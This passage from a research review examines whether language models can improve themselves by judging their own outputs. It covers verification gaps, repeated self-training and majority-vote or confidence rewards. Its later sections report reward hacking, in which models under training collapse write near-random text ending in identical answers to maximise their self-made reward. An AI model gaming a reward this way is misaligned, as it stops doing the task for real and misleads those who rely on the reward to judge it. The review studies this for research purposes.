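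Verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones did not vary consistently with difficulty. A verifier's skill at solving problems helped most at medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, and with strong generators, GPT-4o was sometimes no better as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

### Trivia questions

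Checking the answer to a factual question seems to require the same knowledge as answering it. Song and colleagues tested this on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, which left much room to improve, but the largest gap among all 21 models was 0.79 points. The reported results use only multiple-choice verification, which also failed for some mid-sized models in mathematics, so they show less about what written verification could do.

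Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute the conclusion that factual questions have no gap. They invented 150 facts, for example that the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and fine-tuned eight open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of them. All the models learned to judge claims about these facts before they could produce the answers. More training usually closed this gap. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

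They found a similar difference in commercial models, which they asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 gave the right answer 45% of the time and judged claims correctly 73% of the time. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 65% and 83%. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how often either model gave the right answer.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that the earlier study found no gap because its models had seen the facts often enough for both abilities to converge. But those models got most of the questions wrong, which does not fit this explanation well. It is more likely that the two studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model one true and one false claim, so guessing scores 50%. They compared the result with how often the model could produce the answer unaided, where guessing scores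 almost nothing. On this measure, GPT 5.4 Nano has a gap of 39 points, although it produced almost no correct answers and judged only 39% of claims correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Self-improvement depends on whether a model can reject its own mistakes. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, and it accepted 80% of true scores and 12% of false ones. If it were equally good at rejecting its own errors, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the false scores were made by randomly altering the true ones, and a model's own errors are probably harder for it to reject. Self-improvement might still work for half-learned facts, but Davidson and colleagues did not test whether selecting among a model's own answers improves accuracy.

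Their experiments also point to a risk for closed loops. After further training replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still judged the old one correct. A filter based on those judgments would let outdated answers through.

### Sudoku

Sudoku should be the ideal case for self-improvement. In a 4-by-4 puzzle, every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Solving Sudoku grids of any size is NP-hard, meaning that the computation required by every known method grows explosively with the size of the grid, while checking a finished grid takes little computation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone who can check a solution can also find one by trying candidates until one passes, so the difference between solving and checking is the computation needed for the search.

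Song and colleagues gave their models 288 such puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17.0 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters solved between 0.6% and 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. But the gains did not depend on size alone. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B both started with an accuracy of about 1.7%, but the first lost 0.8 points and the second gained 5.5. Filtering removed all of Llama-2 70B's correct grids, reducing its accuracy to zero.

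Complexity theory describes how the computation an exact procedure needs grows with the size of the problem, but it does not guarantee that a language model can carry out that procedure on a small Sudoku grid. Checking a 4-by-4 grid takes 12 checks, one for each row, column and block, as well as a comparison with the given numbers. A model that gets each of the 12 checks right 95% of the time will accept a correct grid only 54% of the time. Song and colleagues also suspect that models see many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

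The small models could also have failed because they produced so few correct grids that even a decent verifier would have had little to select. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the gap for Qwen-2 72B implies that it was roughly 3.6 times as likely to approve a correct grid as a wrong one. With the same ratio, the 7-billion-parameter model would have had a gap of about 5 points and the 0.5-billion-parameter model about 1.7, but the measured gaps were −0.07 and −0.09. The shortage of correct grids therefore limited what the small models could gain, but they were also poor at verification.

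### Newer models and verification as a skill

Lu and colleagues' tests found the same division between tasks in newer models. Verification helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (a logic problem that is also hard to solve and easy to check) than on factual and specialist questions. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, where checking the product usually means redoing the calculation.

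The scaling trend seems not to hold in reasoning models, where self-verification added almost nothing and better problem-solvers did not gain more from it. Lu and colleagues suggest two reasons: reasoning models already check their work while solving, and the earlier study used older models. The two studies also used different measures. Lu and colleagues' verifier gain corresponds to the absolute gap, which did not rise consistently with size in the older models either.

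They also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, but the benefit of self-verification fell in both families because the models approved more of their own wrong answers. Post-training also made them better at checking answers from other model families. A strong reasoning model may therefore still be useful for checking other models' answers, even if it is not useful for checking its own.

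In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to verify solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for correct solutions and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions. Both rewards came from reference answers, so this is oracle-supervised training and not a closed loop.

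They then had the models judge solutions written by a separate reasoning model:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a matching improvement in verification. Results from the two smaller models support this, but training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems improved its verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training it to verify did.

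Training in verification carried over to solving more consistently. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only to verify solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for those trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. The models trained only to verify also wrote shorter solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens as the same model trained to solve.

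The new skill helped somewhat when the 1.5-billion-parameter model combined its own verdicts with a majority vote. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 55.2% to 56.4%, whereas adding verdicts lowered it from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained to solve problems. The rise on AIME 2025, from 3.3% to 6.7%, amounts to one more correct answer out of 30.

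## How far do repeated rounds of self-training go, compared with training on correct answers?

A single round of filtering typically raises a model's score on school mathematics by a few points. Filtering would matter far more if the model could train on the answers it approved, then judge its new answers, and keep repeating the process. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which judged answers by writing yes-or-no verdicts. The generation-verification gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. On MATH it took four rounds to disappear.

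Part of the first round's gain in the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models came only from learning the answer format. With multiple-choice verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap almost disappeared after one round.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues also tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. From round to round, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The trained model was right more often on one try, but there were more questions it failed to answer correctly in many tries.

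Simple arithmetic shows how average accuracy can rise while pass@10 falls. If training reproduces the filtered answers, and the verifier keeps approving correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by a/b. Suppose a model starts out getting each of two questions right 40% of the time. On the first, a = 3/4 and b = 1/3. On the second, a = 1/3 and b = 3/4, because the verifier tends to approve one particular wrong answer. After three rounds, the model gets the first question right 88% of the time and the second 6% of the time. Average accuracy has risen from 40% to 47%, but average pass@10 has fallen from 99% to 72%. With further rounds the gap vanishes too, because the answers to each question become almost all right or almost all wrong, and filtering them changes almost nothing.

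### Accuracy rises while variety falls

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu and colleagues ran five rounds of self-training on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They selected the training data with an answer key, so errors in the models' own verdicts can't explain the problems they found. The first round used the dataset's own solutions. In each later round, they sampled 50 answers per question and either fine-tuned on the correct ones, ran preference training on pairs of correct and wrong answers, or alternated between the two.

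Accuracy rose with all three methods. On GSM8K, repeated fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy 12.3 points above its first-round score, and the alternating method raised Mistral-7B's by 11.0 points. Gains on MATH and on programming were smaller, and accuracy tended to level off or fall after four or five rounds.

Wu and colleagues then used Mistral-7B to examine what caused the gains. They took the test problems that the first-round model had failed but a later model solved, and gave the first-round model up to 64 more tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training had mainly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. The evidence for this is weak on CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options will almost certainly include the right one, and stronger on GSM8K, where an answer can be any number.

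Solutions became less varied with every method. Wu and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct word sequences, by similarity of meaning, and, for mathematics, by the share of distinct equations. Both correct and wrong answers became more alike, so fewer mistakes alone do not explain the decline.

To test how well the training carried over, they trained on GSM8K and tested on the algebra problems in MATH. Repeated fine-tuning and the alternating method both lowered accuracy there, while repeated preference training raised it. However, a second measure worsened under all three methods:

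disparity = (accuracy on the easiest level − accuracy on the hardest level) / accuracy on the easiest level.

Disparity can rise even when a model improves on both easy and hard problems, so this result does not establish Wu and colleagues' interpretation that progress on simple problems came at the expense of hard ones. For example, if accuracy went from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 4% to 5% on the hardest, disparity would rise from 90% to 92%.

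The decline on other tasks may also depend on the model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the alternating method with Llama-2-70B, the model's accuracy on MATH rose during training on GSM8K, although its solutions became less varied. They suggest that larger models generalise better, but they also trained this one differently, updating a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

Preference training does not reliably protect other skills either. *Better, Faster* reports three rounds of it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with an answer key. Accuracy on GSM8K, the training task, stayed near 92%, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 52.6% after the first round to 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. A modified method that collected more solutions to difficult questions and removed repetitive ones kept MedQA accuracy at about 53.5% throughout.

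In the same work, researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then ran three rounds of sampling ten solutions per question and fine-tuning the model on those that matched the answer key, which raised GSM8K accuracy from 83.9% to 90.0%. Distillation, in which the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the full set of questions, reached 87.8%. On MedQA, three rounds raised accuracy only from 62.5% to 65.3%, compared with 74.0% for distillation. Medical questions depend more on facts, and a model can't learn facts from its own answers if it never produces them.

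### A closed loop next to an answer key

Qi and colleagues ran the same training with and without an answer key, using their puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "Ann and I are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight, and a model scores only if it identifies everyone correctly. A program generates the puzzles, so the correct answers are known and the difficulty can be adjusted.

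The main experiments used instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models from Google. In the closed loop, the model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and gave 16 verdicts on each solution. At a threshold of 0.6, a solution with 10 or more approvals counted as correct and one with 6 or fewer as wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. They then paired approved and rejected solutions to the same puzzle and ran preference training, which minimises

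loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y₊)/π₀(y₊) − log π(y₋)/π₀(y₋) ] ).

Here y₊ is the approved solution, y₋ the rejected one, π(y) the probability the model in training gives to a solution, and π₀(y) the probability under a fixed reference copy. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the approved solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't include correctness, so a pair with reversed labels pushes the model towards the mistake as strongly as a correctly labelled pair pushes it towards the right solution.

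In the oracle-supervised version, the answer key replaced the verdicts, but the model still wrote all the solutions. Most runs trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0%. One closed-loop round raised it to 40.7%, a second to 43.3% and a third to 44.1%. The small gain in the third round is uncertain, because 44.1% was the best result from four thresholds tried in that round. The other three gave 40.4% to 42.6%, all below the second round's score.

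A curriculum that moved from smaller to larger puzzles did slightly better than mixing all the puzzles from the start. After training on puzzles with two or three people, the model generated and judged solutions to puzzles with four or five. Training on these solutions brought its accuracy to 44.8%, compared with at most 41.1% for mixed training. The curriculum also doubled accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people, which were larger than any in training, from 10.3% to 20.6%.

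### How large is the shortfall?

Qi and colleagues report that the closed loop remains 8 to 13 points behind oracle supervision. They measure this against an oracle score of 53.3%, which took two stages of training. The upper end of the range compares it with a single closed-loop round (53.3 − 40.7 = 12.6). Matching the number of stages and the puzzles gives smaller differences:

| Training of Gemma 3 4B (31.0% before) | Own verdicts | Answer key | Difference |
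|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% | 5.9 |
| One stage, 2–5 people mixed | 41.1% | 48.8% | 7.7 |
| Two stages, 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% | 8.5 |

In each row, using the model's own verdicts produced roughly 60% of the improvement that using the answer key did. The gap in points grows from row to row because the improvement from the answer key grows.

The answer key also mattered less in the first stage than in the second. A model that used its own verdicts in the first stage and the key in the second reached 53.3%, the same as one that used the key in both. When the key came first, a second stage that used the model's own verdicts added at most 1.4 points to the 46.6% from the first stage, and it lowered accuracy at two of the four thresholds. If someone can check only some of the answers, these results suggest saving the checks for later.

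The 60% share does not hold for other models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is larger than Gemma 3 4B, but training on its own verdicts produced only about a sixth of the gain it got from the answer key. It rose from 17.3% to 19.4% in the closed loop and to 30.6% with the answer key.

Self-training barely helped Gemma 3 1B. Its score started at 7.8%, rose to 8.4% with the best of the four thresholds, and fell with the other three. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that self-improvement requires a minimum level of ability. Random guessing would score 7.1% on this test, so most of the model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, with little sound reasoning for a verifier to detect. Training with the answer key still raised the score to 12.5%.

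The closed loop came closest to the oracle with revision, in which the verifier writes feedback on a solution and the generator revises it, for up to four rounds. Two consecutive versions enter the training data as a pair when the verifier rejects the first and approves the second. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% this way, against 53.6% with the answer key. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of oracle performance, but the untrained model was already at 89%. Revision gained 5.3 points, or 87% of the oracle's 6.1-point gain. However, the oracle score comes from one stage of training without revision. A second stage with answers added almost seven points for the 4-billion-parameter model, and might have improved the 12-billion-parameter model too.

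Revision helps only if it corrects more solutions than it spoils. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision step by Gemma 3 4B corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. After training with revision, its accuracy was 42.2%, slightly higher than with plain verdicts. In the 1-billion-parameter model, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out, and training with revision left its accuracy at 7.8%.

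### Ordinary mathematics, and the cost

The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning questions that includes proofs and other problems without a simple checkable answer. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on 500 MATH problems and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained between 0.4 and 2.5 points on four mathematics benchmarks. Doubling the training data to 40,000 pairs gave Gemma little further improvement and slightly lowered two of its scores.

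Qi and colleagues suspect that models judge open-ended solutions poorly. That may be true of the training questions, but their checks show that a model's accuracy at judging solutions does not by itself predict how much it improves. On samples of 60 questions, Gemma 3 4B judged 81–89% of MATH solutions correctly, depending on the prompt, and only 53–60% of puzzle solutions. Yet it gained about ten points on the puzzles and less than two on MATH. It already solved three quarters of the MATH problems, so even a verifier that accepts too many solutions would usually be right, and there was less room to improve.

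Qi and colleagues also compared their trained Qwen model with two methods based on reinforcement learning. INTUITOR rewards a model for its own confidence. Absolute Zero has a model invent programming tasks and check its answers by running code, so its loop is not closed. On the 500 MATH problems, Qi and colleagues' model scored 76.0%, INTUITOR 75% and the two versions of Absolute Zero 74.4% and 72.6%. On GSM8K the scores were 90.6%, 87.3%, 84.0% and 83.4%, in the same order. These scores are weak evidence about the methods, because Qi and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 73.5% on MATH and 90.2% on GSM8K, while the other methods mainly start from models without instruction tuning. The researchers say that the comparison is not fully controlled.

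The closed loop also takes a lot of computation. Eight solutions per question with 16 verdicts each come to 128 verdicts per question before any training. Accuracy improved with more solutions and with more verdicts, and extra verdicts usually helped more. A strict threshold of 0.8 left too few pairs to train on.

### Why the loop stalls

The most direct explanation for the fall in pass@k at large k is that the model trains on wrong answers the verifier approved. Song and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model with different verifiers. When they filtered the training data using correct answers, pass@k no longer fell at large k. It still fell when the 72-billion-parameter model was the verifier, since even a much better verifier approves some wrong answers. This is good evidence, but it covers only one small model on one benchmark.

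Qi and colleagues got similar results. One closed-loop round brought Gemma 3 4B to 40.7%. A second round raised it to 53.2% when the answer key was used to label solutions, but only to 43.3% when the model judged them itself. The key was applied only to solutions the model had written, so the model was still producing correct solutions that were useful for training, but it could not pick them out itself.

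The second round gained much less than the first, even though the model had become better at judging solutions. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, Gemma 3 4B at first approved 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round, it approved 31 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so the second round had cleaner data than the first. The errors that survive may be those the model makes consistently, both when it solves a puzzle and when it checks the solution. The sample is small, though, and it came from the training puzzles.

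Coverage can also narrow when every training example passes an exact check, so wrong approvals can't account for every loss. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write short text-editing programs, using an exact interpreter to filter the training examples. The trained model solved more tasks than the base model with 8 samples per task, but the base model solved more with 64 in all four training runs. Strozzi trained each round only on that round's data, which may have made the loss worse, and describes the evidence from four runs as only indicative.

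Solutions with correct final answers can also contain mistakes. According to *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), an arithmetic error or inconsistency often appears in 20–40% of them. A model trained on these solutions can learn the faulty steps even if the final answers were checked against an answer key.

A second explanation is that the loop loses rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples have only a 15% chance of including a correct solution, so most such problems add nothing to the training data even with a perfect verifier. In *Better, Faster*, Qwen2.5-7B produced no correct solution in ten tries for more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions, while easy questions supplied most of the training data. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025)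 found that the share of difficult questions in the self-generated data shrank further over the rounds in models that also process images. This imbalance is well documented, but it is less clear that it causes the stall, because Qi and colleagues' late round with the answer key worked well on solutions from a model that had already been through the loop.

Their pass@32 measurements don't settle the matter either. Over three rounds, Gemma 3 4B's pass@32 on the puzzles rose from 78.0% to 78.8%, while its single-try accuracy rose by 13 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. But random guessing would give a pass@32 of about 60% on these puzzles, so the measure is a poor guide to what the model can solve by reasoning. On 500 MATH problems, pass@32 stayed at about 94%, which is more informative because guessing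 rarely works there.

The most general explanation is that no new information enters a closed loop. This almost certainly sets some limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit lies, since a model may take many rounds to make full use of the information it already has. Improvement can also level off when the feedback is correct. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) analyse loops with verified rewards. In their theory, a better model produces more accepted answers, which gives the next round more data and sustains progress for a while, but improvement eventually levels off.

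*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a loop that gets correct answers from outside the model. Qwen3-4B wrote small Lua programs and predicted their output, and an interpreter ran them to get the true output. Programs that the model got wrong at least once in four tries were added to a pool of training data, which reached 2,100 programs after three rounds. The model's accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled. The training included correct outputs that the model had never predicted, which filtering its own answers could not have supplied. But the pool of problems also grew in each round, whereas Qi and colleagues reused the same puzzles, so the interpreter may not explain all of the improvement.

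*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that new problems may help even without outside answers. The researchers gave models only the names of topics. The model wrote its own questions with draft reasoning and answers. It kept a question if it reached the same answer again from scratch and after rewording the question, but dropped questions that it already answered consistently. A copy of the model was then shown the draft, and the model learned to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing the draft. Over several rounds with new questions, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, by 10.2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The researchers used a dataset's own category labels as topics where available, so some of the gain may come from practice tailored to the test.

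## What happens when agreement or confidence is the reward?

Reinforcement learning shortens each round of the loops in the previous section to a single update, and rewarding agreement or confidence takes much less computation than asking for written verdicts. This training often produces large gains at first, but long runs have repeatedly ended in training collapse, a sharp loss of accuracy that occurs as the model learns to increase its reward without answering correctly.

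### One training step

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on a test's questions without the answers and then scored on the same questions. At each step the model samples 64 solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of these solutions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

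The update depends on how each reward compares with the average for that question. Suppose 24 of the 32 solutions match the label, so the average reward is 0.75. The update makes the matching solutions, which are 0.25 above the average, more probable and the others, which are 0.75 below it, less probable. If all 32 match, every reward equals the average, and the question no longer changes the model. After each update, the model generates new solutions and the label comes from a new vote over them, so it can change from step to step.

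The first reported gains were large. The table shows single-answer accuracy (%) before and after training, with a separate training run for each test. AMC is a school contest easier than AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | 500 MATH problems | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
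| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of the starting scores look too low. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, with a limit of 3,072, and 624 tokens afterward. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit and mark a final answer.

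Zuo and colleagues also explain why training works even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them differed from the wrong answer that won the vote and correctly earned no reward. The 92% is less reassuring given that the model solved only about 13% of the questions, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time. Also, when the vote is wrong, only wrong solutions earn a reward.

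### Confidence as the reward

A model's confidence can be read from its token probabilities, without any vote. Let πₜ(v) be the probability of token v at position t, yₜ the token the model actually wrote there, T the length of the solution and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Researchers have tried several rewards, including these four:

- self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ [ −log V − (1/V) Σᵥ log πₜ(v) ]
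- negative entropy = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ πₜ(v) log πₜ(v)
- average log-probability = (1/T) Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ)
- sequence probability = π₁(y₁) × π₂(y₂) × … × π_T(y_T)

The first reward measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. INTUITOR, one of the methods in Qi and colleagues' comparison, uses this reward. The second reward is higher when entropy is lower. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so this reward is highest when the model is sure what comes next. The last two rewards use only the tokens the model wrote.

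These rewards differ most in how they treat length. Sequence probability favours short solutions. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution has a sequence probability of 35%, and a 100-token solution has one of 0.003%. The average log-probability is the same for both solutions, but padding can raise it. If the model adds 900 repetitive tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the 100-token solution, the geometric mean of the token probabilities rises from 0.90 to 0.98, although the solution is no better.

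### Why the favourite answer takes over

When training penalizes moving away from a reference model with strength β, the best update is the exponential reweighting described earlier, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. A majority-vote reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest, so each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β).

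For example, the model might answer a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. With β = 1 and each update measured from the latest version of the model, these probabilities change as follows.

| Updates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The rewards are the same whether A or B is correct. If A is correct, accuracy rises from 50% to 95%. If B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 3%, and the chance of finding B at least once in ten tries falls from 97% to 25%.

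The favourite keeps gaining because the reference model changes during training. If the penalty always referred to the original model, A would stay at 73% however long training went on. But a fixed reference limits the favourite's gain only if the penalty is strong. At β = 0.005, a value He and colleagues tried, the multiplier is e^200, so the favourite would reach almost exactly 100% even with a fixed reference. In their experiments, that penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

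In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as any training that moves a model towards the responses it is more certain of. Their theory uses the simplest measure of certainty, the probability that the base model gives to a whole response. A model counts as sharpened if, for all but a small share ε of questions, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the base model's most probable response. The definition does not require that response to be correct, so sharpening raises accuracy only if the base model's most probable responses tend to be right, which has to be tested empirically.

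Their account also offers one explanation for why a model doesn't give its best answer in the first place. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be very hard, since picking the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) doesn't always produce it. Training does this search in advance. Once the best response has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding is certain to find it.

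The cost of the search depends on coverage, which Huang, Block and colleagues define as

C = average over questions of 1 / (the base model's probability for its most probable response).

If the most probable response has a 1% chance on every question, C is 100. In the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities provably needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the most probable of many samples comes close to this minimum if the network can represent the filtered responses. The guarantee for reinforcement learning also requires the best response to be more probable than every other response by a fixed ratio. In some cases, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can work without good coverage.

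Choosing the most probable of 50 responses was often more accurate than greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. Fine-tuning on responses chosen this way also improved accuracy in the cases tested, which supports the link between certainty and correctness for those models.

### A theorem and its limits

He et al. prove a similar result for majority-vote rewards. They assume that the vote returns the same answer in every round and that each update covers at least a fixed share of the distance to the best possible update. The probability of this favourite then approaches 100%. The remaining shortfall eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is e^(−1/β) if every update is the best possible. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a related proposition, which also concludes that the favourite wins whether or not it is correct.

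To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The model's most likely answer to each problem started at 7–15% and reached about 99% within 50 steps, and the vote picked the same answer throughout. Their main experiments, however, use only eight samples per question. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a vote among eight samples picks something other than the most likely answer about a third of the time, compared with about 3% for 64 samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong from cases where a small sample fails to identify that answer.

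For the confidence rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof, and it doesn't cover self-certainty. An improbable solution can score high on self-certainty, so that reward doesn't simply favour the solutions that are already most probable.

The theorem also treats each question separately. Under that assumption, a trained model would end up exactly as accurate as the original model's majority vote, but real models end up both above and below this level. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% right with a single answer, while the original model reached only 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 samples. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter version were 48.9% and 37.3%. (He et al. label these as AIME 2024 scores, but the trained scores are identical to those Zuo et al. report for AMC.) In other runs, accuracy has fallen almost to zero. Both outcomes probably occur because the model uses the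 same weights for all questions, so an update on one question changes the answers to others. This can spread a useful habit, such as finishing a solution cleanly, or a trick for earning the reward.

### The rise and the fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared majority-vote rewards with rewards for correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on recent AIME and AMC problems outside the training data. When the model trained on MATH or on older AIME problems, both rewards led to about the same peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy with the vote reward roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell. That peak was 75% of the accuracy eventually reached by training on correct answers, which kept improving. With the vote reward, accuracy also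 collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the data.

During the collapse, the self-made reward rose sharply while the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum majority-vote reward because identical answers always agree.

A model's final answers can go wrong while its reasoning is still correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, both of which earned the full reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also correctly derived the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0.

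He et al. looked for settings that would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards (majority vote and the four confidence rewards above) and varied the temperature, the number of samples, the penalty and the number of updates per batch. At first, training on majority vote matched or beat training on correct answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

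The failures took different forms:

- Under majority vote and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly, without a full collapse in the first pass through the data.
- Under sequence probability, solutions became very short.
- Under negative entropy and average log-probability, the model padded its solutions with repeated text.

Majority-vote training collapsed sooner with more samples per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer finished the whole pass without collapsing. This fits the arithmetic above, since the model's most common answer wins the vote more consistently in a larger sample, so training strengthens it faster. Reusing old samples for many small updates was worse still, and the model collapsed within 20 steps in the most extreme setting.

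He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for every reward based on the model's own agreement or confidence. Their evidence is strong for four of the five rewards but weaker for self-certainty. In their results, training with self-certainty stayed stable regardless of the number of samples, though it brought little improvement.

### What happens to single problems

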